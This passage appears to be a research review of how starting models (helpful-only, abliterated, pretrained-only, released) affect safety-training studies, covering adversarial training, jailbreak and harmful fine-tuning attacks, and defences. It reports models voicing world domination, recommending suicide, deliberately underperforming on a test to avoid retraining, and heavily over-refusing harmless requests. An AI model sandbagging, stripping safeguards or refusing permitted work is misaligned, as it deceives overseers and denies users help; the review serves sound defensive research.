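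The product of accuracy and compliance is also about 0.25, not zero, for a model that guesses on the multiple-choice questions and complies with every request. It assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful requests as on the harmless questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is too high if it isn't. They tested only Llama and Qwen models, and none with safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. FAR.AI's announcement, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, adds that the software includes only two ways to remove safeguards, uses small datasets that may not bring out everything a model can do, and may need adapting for pretrained-only models.

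The announcement calls the resulting models "helpful-only". They comply, but each is a released model whose refusals have been suppressed or overwritten, so it may differ from a model trained only to be helpful.

### Helpful-only models

AI companies train helpful-only models mainly for internal use. For example, a company testing whether its model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon learns little from a version that refuses to answer. Companies rarely publish how they make these models, but many probably start as safety-trained models, so there is no sharp distinction between a helpful-only model and one whose refusals were trained away.

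*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with Jinx 32B, a public helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B. The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. After complying, Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often said their answers were inappropriate when a user asked about them.

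Some models instead complied too readily. Most of these still helped with harmful requests when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. Most also endorsed users' delusions. This matters when choosing a starting model because a defence that relies on system prompts would look weaker on such a model than on one that refuses when told to.

Some helpful-only models also give harmful answers to harmless questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave such answers far less often, and mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject, and fine-tuning on harmless text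 written by people made this more frequent. Training such a model to refuse may also make it better behaved in general. But the training may only be undoing damage from the helpful-only training, and a released model doesn't have that damage.

Since nobody outside the companies knows how most of these models were made, the MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers also made their own by training Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, all safety-trained, to comply with harmful requests. The new models showed many of the same problems, including emergent misalignment, regret after complying and disregard for system prompts that ask for refusal. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, the models still refused harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment. The content of the training data therefore seems to matter, not just the further training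 itself.

Starting from a pretrained-only model did not avoid emergent misalignment, and the same training often produced more of it than when starting from a safety-trained model. The amount also depended on which model had written the examples of compliance, even though the requests were identical and every answer was harmful. Two helpful-only models that comply equally often can therefore be quite different starting points.

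To remedy this, they propose training a character as well as compliance. They wrote a constitution, a document that describes how a helpful-only model should behave and why, and trained models on questions and answers about it. They also trained one variant on synthetic documents based on the constitution. These models still complied with harmful requests, but showed less emergent misalignment, rarely expressed regret and were better at following system-prompt instructions to refuse.

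They still often endorsed delusions, despite training meant to prevent it, and often described themselves as ordinary safety-trained assistants when asked how they had been trained. The models trained on synthetic documents more often underperformed on purpose in an arithmetic test when told that a good score would lead to retraining. They also responded less warmly to users in distress. Such a model may be a better starting point than one trained only to comply, but it differs from a released model in character as well as in its lack of refusals.

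### Whether safety is then learned from scratch

A model that complies with everything and then learns to refuse has learned safety from scratch only if the starting model had lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and not just the habit of refusing them. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) measured how clearly models separate the two kinds of request internally, using 16 pairs of requests with similar wording, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. The measure was the distance between a model's average activations for the two groups, in standard deviations. The paper also counted how often each model complied with 20 other harmful requests.

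| Model | Kind | Signal | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Released | 4.66 | 2.91 to 7.21 | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53 to 6.61 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Released | 5.67 | 4.03 to 10.30 | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82 to 5.27 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DarkIdol | Refusals trained away | 5.45 | 2.36 to 6.08 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolphin | Trained on data without refusals | 1.38 | 0.46 to 2.39 | 82% |
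| Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained-only | 0.69 | 0.76 to 2.70 | 75% |

The abliterated Gemma complied with every request and its signal barely changed, while the abliterated Llama complied almost as often but lost about two-fifths of its signal. Messenger attributes the difference to the models' makers, who used different procedures that are both called abliteration. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals and leave the signal almost unchanged, as it did in DarkIdol. Dolphin, which is close to a helpful-only model, looks more like the pretrained-only model.

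These measurements are rough. The intervals overlap even for the two Llama models, and the pretrained-only Llama's estimate lies outside its own interval. A model with a true compliance rate of 85% would comply with all 20 requests about once in 26 tries. Messenger classified answers by searching for refusal phrases, and the released Llama's 57% compliance is hard to reconcile with the 98.4% refusal rate that Halloran reports for it on a different test. The table is better evidence that models called "abliterated" differ internally than it is of exactly how much any model retains.

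Still, the Gemma result is a serious problem for the claim that safety is learned from scratch. If an abliterated model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, safety training only has to reconnect that distinction to refusal. Halloran's later training fits this reading, because harmless examples restored a good deal of refusal and could hardly have taught the models what counts as harmful. However, a few refusals among the 243,000 examples could also have restored it. The helpful-only models that the MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers trained also seem to keep some distinction, since internal measures associated with guilt and desperation were higher when the models answered harmful requests than when they answered harmless ones.

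Even pretrained-only models may already have a refusal mechanism. Messenger interprets their low signal as a sign that they never learned to separate the two kinds of request. But in the pretrained-only versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, erasing the refusal direction removed nearly all refusals, and adding it raised refusal considerably. Directions taken from the chat versions also worked. These models appear to have the mechanism before safety training strengthens it. Erasing the direction did not work in LLaMA 1, so this may not hold for every model. Llama 3 may also lack the mechanism, or Messenger's measure may miss it in models that have not learned a chat format.

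Any structure that abliteration left behind affects how to interpret Kumar and colleagues' results more than it affects their comparison of the two training methods, since both methods started from the same abliterated models. The results may show how well each method restores refusal in a model that once had it. A model that never had safety training might need much more data, and a different method might work better for it.

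### What each start can stand in for

A pretrained-only model is the best available stand-in for what a developer has before safety training, so it is also the best choice for studying how much safety data a new model needs. It can't stand in for an assistant that already follows instructions. If the training under test also teaches the model to hold a conversation, researchers can't tell whether the scores changed because of that or because of the rest of the training. They can largely solve this by first training the models in both arms to follow harmless instructions, as long as they then check how often those models refuse.

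An abliterated model suits comparisons between training methods because it can have plenty of headroom while keeping most of its abilities. It also represents a real situation, in which someone has tampered with an open model and someone else wants to repair it. But it can't represent the released model it came from, which still refuses.

Models that have lost their refusals through fine-tuning are the right starting point for studying how to repair a customer's fine-tuned model, whether the harm was deliberate or accidental. They are less suitable for comparing safety methods in general, because the earlier fine-tuning may also have damaged their ability to follow instructions or answer accurately. Comparing them with versions fine-tuned only on the harmless part of the same data would help separate that damage from the loss of refusals.

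A well-made helpful-only model comes closest to a capable assistant without refusals, so it is useful for testing how to add refusals. But most researchers can't access the companies' own helpful-only models, and the public ones vary widely in character. A helpful-only model that is already misaligned or ignores its system prompt can't stand in for a released model on any test involving those traits.

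Testing a method on two starting models with different side effects can remove many of these doubts, though no single starting model removes them all. If the method increases refusal both in an abliterated model and in a pretrained-only model that has learned to follow harmless instructions, the structure left over in the abliterated model can't easily explain the gain in the pretrained-only one. If the method works only on the abliterated model, it most likely depends on that model's earlier safety training.

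## Adversarial training from weakly and strongly refusing models

Researchers have tried adversarial training both on models that rarely refuse and on released chat models that refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request. A released chat model is closer to what people use, but researchers first have to find requests that still get harmful answers from it, both to train on and to measure the result. Studies since 2024 have found such requests in several ways.

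### R2D2, from a pretrained-only model

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested 18 attacks on 33 models with a new list of 510 harmful requests. They also proposed an adversarial training method, R2D2, and applied it to the pretrained-only version of Mistral 7B. They seem to have chosen this model because they used the training code for Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same pretrained weights. They call Zephyr 7B the natural comparison, and don't cite headroom as a reason for their choice.

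R2D2 trains against GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to a request. One GCG attack takes about 20 minutes on a model of this size, which is too long to repeat from scratch at every training step, so Mazeika and colleagues keep a pool of 180 attacked requests and improve them as training proceeds. At each step they draw eight requests, each paired with a harmful target text, and run five rounds of GCG to make the current model more likely to produce that text. They then update the model on the improved attacks. Every 50 steps they reset a fifth of the pool to keep it varied.

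The update combines two losses:

away loss = −log(1 − p(harmful target | attacked request))

toward loss = −log p(fixed refusal | attacked request)

The away loss is 0.69 when the model gives the harmful target a probability of 50% and 0.01 when that probability is 1%, so it becomes small once an attack stops working. The toward loss stays large until the model gives one particular refusal sentence. This training would therefore still change a starting model that already refuses with different wording, though perhaps mainly in how it words its refusals. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model from refusing everything.

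After 500 steps, GCG had an attack success rate of 5.9% against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's safety-trained models. Averaged over all the attacks, however, both Llama models had lower success rates than the R2D2 model, which had the third-lowest. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewords the request.

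The R2D2 model was more robust than Zephyr against every attack, but this comparison can't show how much of that gain ordinary safety training would have produced. Zephyr's developers trained it mainly for helpfulness, so R2D2 differs from Zephyr both in being trained to refuse and in being trained on attacks. Separating these effects would require a third model, trained from the same Mistral weights on the same refusals but with plain harmful requests instead of attacks.

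Llama 2 Chat gives a rough idea of what that third model might score. After Meta's safety training, GCG succeeded against it about 30% of the time. If ordinary safety training would have brought Mistral to a similar level, R2D2 itself would account for the further drop to 6% against GCG, and it might add nothing against the average attack. But Llama 2 Chat had different pretraining and much more safety data, so this is only a guess.

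### Continuous attacks, from chat models

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, started instead from the chat models Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Llama 2 7B. They wanted a range of model families and sizes, and did not select for how much the models refused. In HarmBench, Llama 2 7B Chat had one of the two lowest average attack success rates, so it probably left less room for improvement than Mistral or Zephyr.

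Xhonneux and colleagues' attacks slightly shift a request's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text inside the model, instead of changing the text itself. The shift is in whatever direction makes the harmful answer more likely. One such attack takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's. Their first method, CAT, uses much the same losses as R2D2. Their second, CAPO, uses a preference loss similar to DPO and doesn't need ordinary conversations in training, because the loss already discourages drift from the starting model.

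CAPO depends on a starting model that already refuses harmful requests. The reference copy of that model receives each request without the attack, and Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that this works because the copy already assigns safe answers roughly the right probability. A pretrained-only or abliterated model would therefore make a poor reference.

CAT made all five models more robust on average, although PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral. On Zephyr, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time after CAT, compared with 40% against the R2D2 model. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests. But these tests used only 40 requests, so the Zephyr comparison is between 4 successes and 16. An attack with a true success rate of 7% would still fail on all 40 requests about one time in 18.

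Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with CAPO but without attacks, and found no gain in robustness. Evaluating R2D2 requires a similar comparison, but with a different starting model. Gemma had already learned to refuse plain harmful requests, so it had little more to learn from further training on plain requests. The same training might have helped pretrained-only Mistral a great deal.

The R2D2 model also refused many harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story", yet it explained how to build a bomb when the request began with "Could you please". Most requests in HarmBench's training data are phrased as commands, and the model seems partly to have learned to refuse that phrasing, which may explain some of its low attack success rate.

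Common tests of general ability can miss this problem. MMLU and similar tests usually present questions without chat formatting, so a model that refuses nearly everything in conversation can still score well. MT-Bench does use chat formatting, but its questions are worded differently from HarmBench's commands. Mazeika and colleagues reported an MT-Bench score of 6.0 for the R2D2 model, not far below the 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model.

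### Mining the failures of released Llama models

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Gupta, Shah and Zhang applied adversarial training to two released models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. The 8B model is the same one that left Kumar and colleagues so little room to test their curriculum. Gupta and colleagues found more room by testing it with jailbreak prompts, which present a harmful request as role-play or a hypothetical. On WildJailbreak, a set of such prompts, the starting attack success rate was 11.5% for the 8B model and 20.1% for the 3B model. On ClearHarm, a list of clearly harmful requests, the 8B model started at 1.1%.

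To find training examples, Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 other prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 answers to each, and had three judges vote on every answer. For each model, about half the prompts never drew a harmful answer, and fewer than ten always did. The rest, 2,388 for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B, sometimes did. They trained each model on the half of these prompts that drew harmful answers most often, at least 9.4% of the time for the 8B model and 12.5% for the 3B. The training target for each prompt was one of the model's own harmless answers.

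They also trained each model on a random half of the same prompts. As a control, they did the same amount of training on ordinary harmless prompts, again with the model's own answers. In the table, "disguised" means harmless prompts from WildJailbreak written like jailbreaks, and "plain" means ordinary harmless prompts.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | ClearHarm attack success | Refusal, disguised | Refusal, plain |
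|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 11.5% | 1.1% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 8B, control | 12.8% | 6.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| 8B, hardest half | 2.1% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| 8B, random half | 3.1% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| 3B, none | 20.1% | 8.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| 3B, control | 11.8% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| 3B, hardest half | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| 3B, random half | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 43.5% |

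The measured benefit of adversarial training depends on whether the comparison is with the starting model or with the control arm, which was trained only on harmless data. On the 3B model, harmless training alone lowered the WildJailbreak rate by 8.3 points, so the hardest prompts account for at most 10.7 of the 19-point fall. On ClearHarm, harmless training made both models worse, most clearly the 8B, which went from 1.1% to 6.8%. The 8B model trained on hard prompts did 1 point better on ClearHarm than its starting model, but 6.7 points better than the control arm. Adversarial training may therefore have helped partly by preventing damage that fine-tuning on harmless data would otherwise have done, which a comparison with the starting model can't show.

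Each arm appears to be a single run with one random seed, so differences of a few points between arms may be due to chance. The training prompts and the main test come from the same collection, so the models may have learned to recognise its style. ClearHarm comes from another source, but the 8B model had almost no room to improve on it, so its ClearHarm results are little help in judging whether it learned more than that.

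### Over-refusal as a second outcome

Over-refusal rose far more than attack success fell. On Gupta and colleagues' two sets of disguised harmless prompts, refusal rose from 14–22% before training to 74–94% after. In the control arm it rose by at most about 10 points, so ordinary fine-tuning doesn't explain the increase.

A safety-trained model with almost no harmful answers left to remove can still start refusing many more harmless requests. The 8B model initially refused 4.5% of plain harmless prompts, so that rate could still rise by about 95 points, and training raised it to 32%. Testing only on ClearHarm would have shown a change from 1.1% to 0.1%, which might have suggested that the training did almost nothing. The increase in refusals shows that the training did more than that, but not that it made the model safer, because training that only made the model refuse at random would also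 increase over-refusal.

Relative to the control arm, training on the hardest half lowered the 8B model's log-odds of attack success on WildJailbreak by 1.9 and raised its log-odds of refusing disguised harmless prompts by 2.4. For the 3B model, the decrease was 2.5 and the increase was 3.7. The two changes are only loosely comparable, because a harmful answer and a refusal aren't exact opposites, but they suggest that the models mostly learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak and learned much less about which of these prompts are harmful.

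To remedy this, Gupta and colleagues alternated the jailbreak prompts with an equal number of disguised harmless ones, each paired with a helpful answer from the model itself. They trained the control arm for correspondingly longer on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak attack success | Refusal, disguised | Refusal, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, longer control | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% |
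| 8B, hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| 8B, random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 3B, longer control | 15.7% | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| 3B, hardest half, mixed | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| 3B, random half, mixed | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

The mixture raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 points but removed much of the over-refusal. The 8B model trained on the mixed random half refused disguised harmless prompts about as often as its control arm and had a much lower attack success rate. On the second set of disguised prompts, however, it refused 39.8%, compared with 24.2% for the control arm. The 3B model still refused more than half of such prompts, and Gupta and colleagues suspect that a model of this size is less able to tell harmful and harmless prompts apart.

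Mixing also made it easier to test whether the hardest prompts are better than random ones. Without mixing, attack success on the 3B model was about 1% with either set of prompts, which Gupta and colleagues say left little room for the choice to matter. With mixing, attack success was about 3 percentage points lower with the hardest half than with random prompts on both models. On the log-odds scale, the advantage for the 8B model was nearly the same with mixing (−0.47) as without it (−0.40), which is consistent with a constant effect that looks smaller in percentage points when attack success is near zero.

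The models trained on the hardest prompts also refused disguised harmless prompts more often than those trained on random ones, by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B. Their lower attack success rates could come simply from refusing more. Gupta and colleagues accept that choosing the hardest prompts shifts the balance towards safety without being better overall.

### Training on rare failures

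In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski searched more extensively for failures. They trained the released chat models Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. In each round they attacked the current model with GCG, PAIR and three other methods and kept only the attacks that worked. For Llama they also sampled 256 answers to each plain request and kept the request if any answer was harmful. The search took about 228,000 attempts per round, or about 2,280 per request. They kept at most 16 prompts for each combination of request and attack so that the easiest failures wouldn't dominate.

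The training then uses two copies of the model. The first, the student, answers the attacked request. If a judge finds the answer harmful, the second, the teacher, receives the original request without the attack and processes the student's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each point the teacher produces its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Because the request is plainly harmful without the attack, the teacher's probabilities often favour turning back to a refusal, even halfway through a harmful answer.

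This method needs a starting model that already refuses harmful requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues drop any request that the teacher answers harmfully without an attack, and they tell Llama's teacher that the request is harmful and that it must refuse. An abliterated model would produce many failures to train on, but it would probably be a poor teacher.

They compare their models with released ones trained by an earlier method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), which trains on a fixed refusal and penalises a harmful answer. The second column of the table counts a request as a success if any of the attacks worked. The third column comes from sampling many answers to the plain request, which finds failures that a single answer would usually miss. The last column gives the number of different answers among 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests.

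| Model | Any attack | Plain request | Harmless XSTest requests answered | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, released | 100% | 29% | 84.0% | 99,699 |
| Qwen, DAT | 44% | 1% | 50.0% | 268 |
| Qwen, self-distillation | 14% | 1% | 31.2% | 99,981 |
| Qwen, DAT, then self-distillation | 1% | 0% | 35.2% | 77 |
| Llama, released | 100% | 37% | 80.0% | 67,289 |
| Llama, DAT | 47% | 0% | 42.4% | 161 |
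| Llama, self-distillation | 8% | 5% | 44.0% | 72,999 |

With enough attempts, both released models had the maximum possible headroom. The two trained Qwen models both had a rate of 1% on plain requests, which made them hard to distinguish. Under the attacks, their rates differed by 30 points, mostly because of PAIR.

The two Qwen models also behaved differently when Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced them to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. With no forced opening, both almost always refused. After eight forced tokens, the DAT model no longer refused directly, but it complied in only a minority of cases and otherwise stopped or produced repetitive, broken text. The self-distilled model still refused directly in a substantial share of cases, although its advantage shrank as the opening grew longer.

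Akhondzadeh and colleagues explain the difference with what they call recovery probability, the chance that a model ends up refusing after a given opening. Training on a fixed refusal makes refusing from a blank start very likely, but it doesn't directly determine what happens after an opening that the training never included. For self-distillation they prove a limit:

|student's recovery probability − teacher's recovery probability| ≤ √(K/2)

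K measures how far the student's continuations, under attack, differ from the teacher's. If K is 0.02, their probabilities of recovering differ by at most 0.1. If K is 2 or more, the limit is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The limit also guarantees nothing when the teacher fails to recover. In addition, the training only approximates the loss in the proof.

The DAT models' refusals are narrow. On plain harmful requests, DAT made Llama's standard refusals about 16 times more likely per token than before training, but made generic refusals roughly 15,000 times less likely. Self-distillation made both slightly more likely. It also lowered the probability of harmful answers much less than DAT did, which may be why the self-distilled Llama still failed on 5% of plain requests while the DAT model failed on none.

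The Qwen rows include self-distillation from two starting models. Training from the released model kept its varied answers, while training from the DAT model produced only 77 different answers, one of which made up 99.89% of the total. The teacher is a copy of the current model, so the student inherits its way of refusing. Starting from the DAT model gave the lowest attack success rate of all, but DAT had already lowered the rate from 100% to 44%, so this result doesn't make it the better start for judging self-distillation.

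The self-distilled models' results are less impressive because the models over-refuse. The Qwen model answered only 31.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, fewer than the DAT model. It refused or lectured on 68% of requests that use words with a harmless second meaning, up from 8% before training. Asked how to kill a Python process, it first called this inappropriate and then gave the commands. Its MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point, so MMLU again did not reveal the over-refusal.

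Akhondzadeh and colleagues also ran one round of ordinary training on refusals for Llama, as a closer comparison than DAT. Both methods included training on harmless conversations to limit over-refusal. The resulting model answered 40.4% of harmless XSTest requests, against 75.6% after one round of self-distillation. After three rounds, no attack worked on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless ones. This favours self-distillation, but the models had different attack success rates after one round, and the two methods used harmless conversations in different ways. Akhondzadeh and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show that their method is better. To find out, they would have to compare over-refusal between models that are equally hard to attack.

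### Choosing a model with room to improve

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen (Anthropic), Wen (UC Berkeley) and Kirchner (Anthropic), required starting models to have headroom. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including compliance with jailbreaks. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

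Chen and colleagues say they wanted models that show the failure in question. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly safe, and a model qualified only if it started between 0.05 and 0.9 on every safety test for that failure. Above 0.9, a test leaves too little room for improvement. Below 0.05, the model may lack an ability that the test requires. Each test also needed at least 25 separately scored items. They then chose the qualifying model with the most room to improve. For jailbreaks, this was Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Given the score limits, it must have started with a failure rate between 10% and 95% on every jailbreak test.

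They report results as the share of headroom closed:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

This is the relative reduction in the failure rate. For models that start near the ceiling, it would depend on a handful of answers, so excluding those models makes the measure much more reliable.

The agents' best method for jailbreaks closed 67% of the headroom, averaged over three attacks. The best of seven ideas from human researchers closed about 10%, although the humans, unlike the agents, couldn't revise their ideas. A starting model with few failures could hardly have shown such a clear difference. Chen and colleagues note that the 67% is somewhat too high because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

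Over-refusal could easily have inflated these results. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had agents improve the score on one jailbreak test at a time, and rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Even the best accepted methods hardly improved safety on tests the agents had not worked on.

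The limits on other side effects were looser. The best jailbreak method from the main experiment lowered Phi-4-mini's instruction-following score by about 10 points but still passed, because the test was too small to rule out chance.

Chen and colleagues then applied that method to Olmo-3-7B, a model 1.8 times as large. The method kept its advantage on StrongREJECT, which the agents had never seen, and the trained model was at least as safe as the original in conversations with an AI auditor. The study's headline figure of 4.7 times comes from another behaviour, power seeking. The jailbreak result is therefore evidence that the method transfers to a somewhat larger model from a different developer, but it provides little evidence about models that already refuse almost everything.

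The ceiling effect returned with much larger models. Chen and colleagues had agents train GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B against ten kinds of harm at once, and most of the scores were already close to the safe limit. Their usual average multiplies the results together, so one score with no room to improve would have made the total zero. They instead averaged only the scores that improved, then multiplied by the share of the ten that had improved. For example, a method gets a total of 5% if it achieves half the possible improvement on one kind of harm and none on the other nine. This keeps the total usable, but a method can still lose points for failing to improve a score that had almost no room to improve.

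For one of Anthropic's models, the researchers could start from an early version, which outside researchers rarely have. This version of Claude Opus 4.8 had received some supervised training, including on safety-related data, but not most of Anthropic's later alignment training. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score across the ten behaviours, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. An early version like this has room to improve without the side effects of abliteration or harmful fine-tuning. The comparison with the released model is less reliable, because the agents chose their data using the same kind of audit that produced both figures, while Anthropic's training had to serve many other purposes.

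## Harmful fine-tuning: the starting model has to refuse first

Studies of harmful fine-tuning measure how much refusal the training removes, so they need a starting model that refuses. The released chat models that left Kumar and colleagues so little room for improvement are good starting points here. But some released models refuse too little to qualify, and attacks on the others often remove almost all refusal, so scores cluster at the opposite limit.

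### Which models and runs qualify

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee et al., 2026) tested whether freezing the layers that seem to control refusal protects a model from harmful fine-tuning. The study trained six released models on between 5 and 100 harmful examples, with three random seeds for each amount. Before training, these models refused 91% to 100% of AdvBench requests. The study excluded a seventh model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, because it refused only 16% to 18%.

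Training could have lowered Mistral's refusal rate by at most 18 points. Mistral also can't meet the study's definition of a successful attack, which requires a refusal rate of at least 50% before training and at most 20% after it. Mistral starts below 20%, so without the 50% condition it would have counted as successfully attacked before any training.

Lee and colleagues also excluded runs in which the attack failed. They did 99 runs to find out where in the network refusal breaks down, and kept 72. They dropped nine runs that used Mistral and 18 in which the trained model still refused more than 20% of requests. All 18 had used only five or ten harmful examples.

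The two exclusions limit the findings in different ways. Excluding Mistral depends only on how it behaved before training, so it can't distort comparisons among the other models, but the findings may not apply to models that rarely refuse. Excluding failed attacks makes sense when the question is where refusal breaks down, because that can only be studied in runs where it does. But this selects runs by their outcome. For Qwen2.5-14B at ten examples, only two of the three seeds remain, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the selection biases their results for small amounts of data. The 72 runs also can't show how often harmful fine-tuning works, because they include only successful attacks.

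Leaving out Mistral also weakened the statistics. The six models come from four families, and all four would show a pattern in the same direction by chance one time in 16, so even a pattern found in every family can't reach the usual 5% threshold. A fifth family would have lowered that probability to one in 32. All the harmful examples came from a single collection, so the results may also depend on its style.

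### Attacks that all end near 100%

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an interim report from FAR.AI, describes attacks on four models that refused almost every harmful request at the start. One was a 70-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. Before fine-tuning, Gemini had the highest harmfulness score on StrongREJECT, at 6%. Afterwards, all four models scored above 80% and hardly ever refused. FAR.AI had already shown a similar weakness in GPT-4 in 2023.

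The harmfulness score depends on how specific and convincing the answers are, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of requests got a harmful answer. Murphy and colleagues also added a jailbreak phrase to the requests during training and in the tests that followed, while the scores from before training appear to come from plain requests. Some of the rise may therefore be due to the phrase alone. The phrase's share is probably small, because most of the jailbreak prompts they tried on the starting models had much weaker effects, but testing those models with the same phrase would have shown how large it was.

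A rise from 6% to over 80% leaves little doubt that the attack works. It is much less useful for identifying the most vulnerable model or the strongest attack, because once several attacks have removed nearly all refusals, their success rates can hardly differ. Researchers can still compare the attacks by how much data each one needs. In the next table, from Lee and colleagues' results, an attack "works" if it leaves a refusal rate of 20% or less.

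| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after 100 examples | Fewest examples that worked on all three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92–96% | 0% | 5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91–93% | 0% | 5 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99–100% | 0–2% | 25 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99–100% | 1–6% | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97–99% | 0–1% | 25 |

The six models look alike after 100 examples, but some needed five times as much data as others before the fine-tuning succeeded. Tulu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share pretrained weights, so the difference between them must come from what their developers did after pretraining. These thresholds are rough. In a separate set of training runs, fine-tuning OLMo-2-13B did not succeed with either five or ten examples.

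The attack success rate can barely change even when the fine-tuning data differ greatly. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 1,000 examples, with the harmful share ranging from 10% to 90%. Without a defence, the attack success rates were 95%, 98%, 98%, 99% and 97% as the harmful share rose. The lowest and highest rates differ by four answers out of 100, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five.

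Researchers can also rank attacks or models by how many training steps it takes before the model stops refusing. Hu and colleagues tracked the first word of each answer and found that Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 switched from refusing to complying within 10 to 15 steps, while Llama-2 took 20 to 25. Yet in their main tests, Llama-2 ended with the highest attack success rate of the three, 99%. Step counts are comparable only if the training settings match, since larger updates can remove refusals in fewer steps.

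The quality of the answers also matters, because a worse attack can get a higher harmfulness score. Murphy and colleagues tried one version of their attack on the DeepSeek model that scored over 93% for harmfulness, with only 1.7% refusals. When they read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that the answers were much worse. They instead reported a version with a lower score, after checking that it usually gave detailed answers.

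Their judge also made a different kind of mistake. PAIR, the rewording attack, turned a question about deceiving a doctor to obtain stimulants into one about a fictional character who feels overwhelmed. The judge gave the answer a high harmfulness score, although it would be of little use to someone who wanted to deceive a doctor. Errors like this matter most when attacks have similar scores near the top of the scale, because they can then determine how the attacks rank.

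Pooling results from many attacks recovers some detail that a single rate hides. Across more than 30 versions, the DeepSeek model gave seven answers even to the request it refused most often, and 15 to the next. So the few remaining refusals don't seem to reflect a type of harm that the model reliably refuses to help with.

Attacks can also differ in how much of the model's general ability they preserve. An attacker generally wants a model that still works, but harmful fine-tuning doesn't always produce one. Halloran's fine-tuned Llama, for example, lost most of its ability to follow instructions. A comparison of attacks therefore needs to test general ability as well as responses to harmful requests.

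### Three numbers for a defence

A defence against harmful fine-tuning succeeds if the model still refuses after the attack, but an undefended model also still refuses if the attack fails. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the attack success rate for the starting model, for the model attacked without the defence, and for the model given the same attack with the defence in place.

Hu and colleagues report all three for GradShield, a filter for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. It estimates how much each training example would weaken refusal and removes the worst ones. The estimate is:

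harmfulness of an example = g · s

Here g is the gradient of the training loss on that example, and s is the direction of weight change that makes refusal more likely. Training moves the weights against g, so if g and s point the same way, training on the example makes refusal less likely, and the example gets a high score. To find s, Hu and colleagues measure how strongly the model favours "I", the usual start of a refusal, over "Sure" as the first word of its response to a harmful request.

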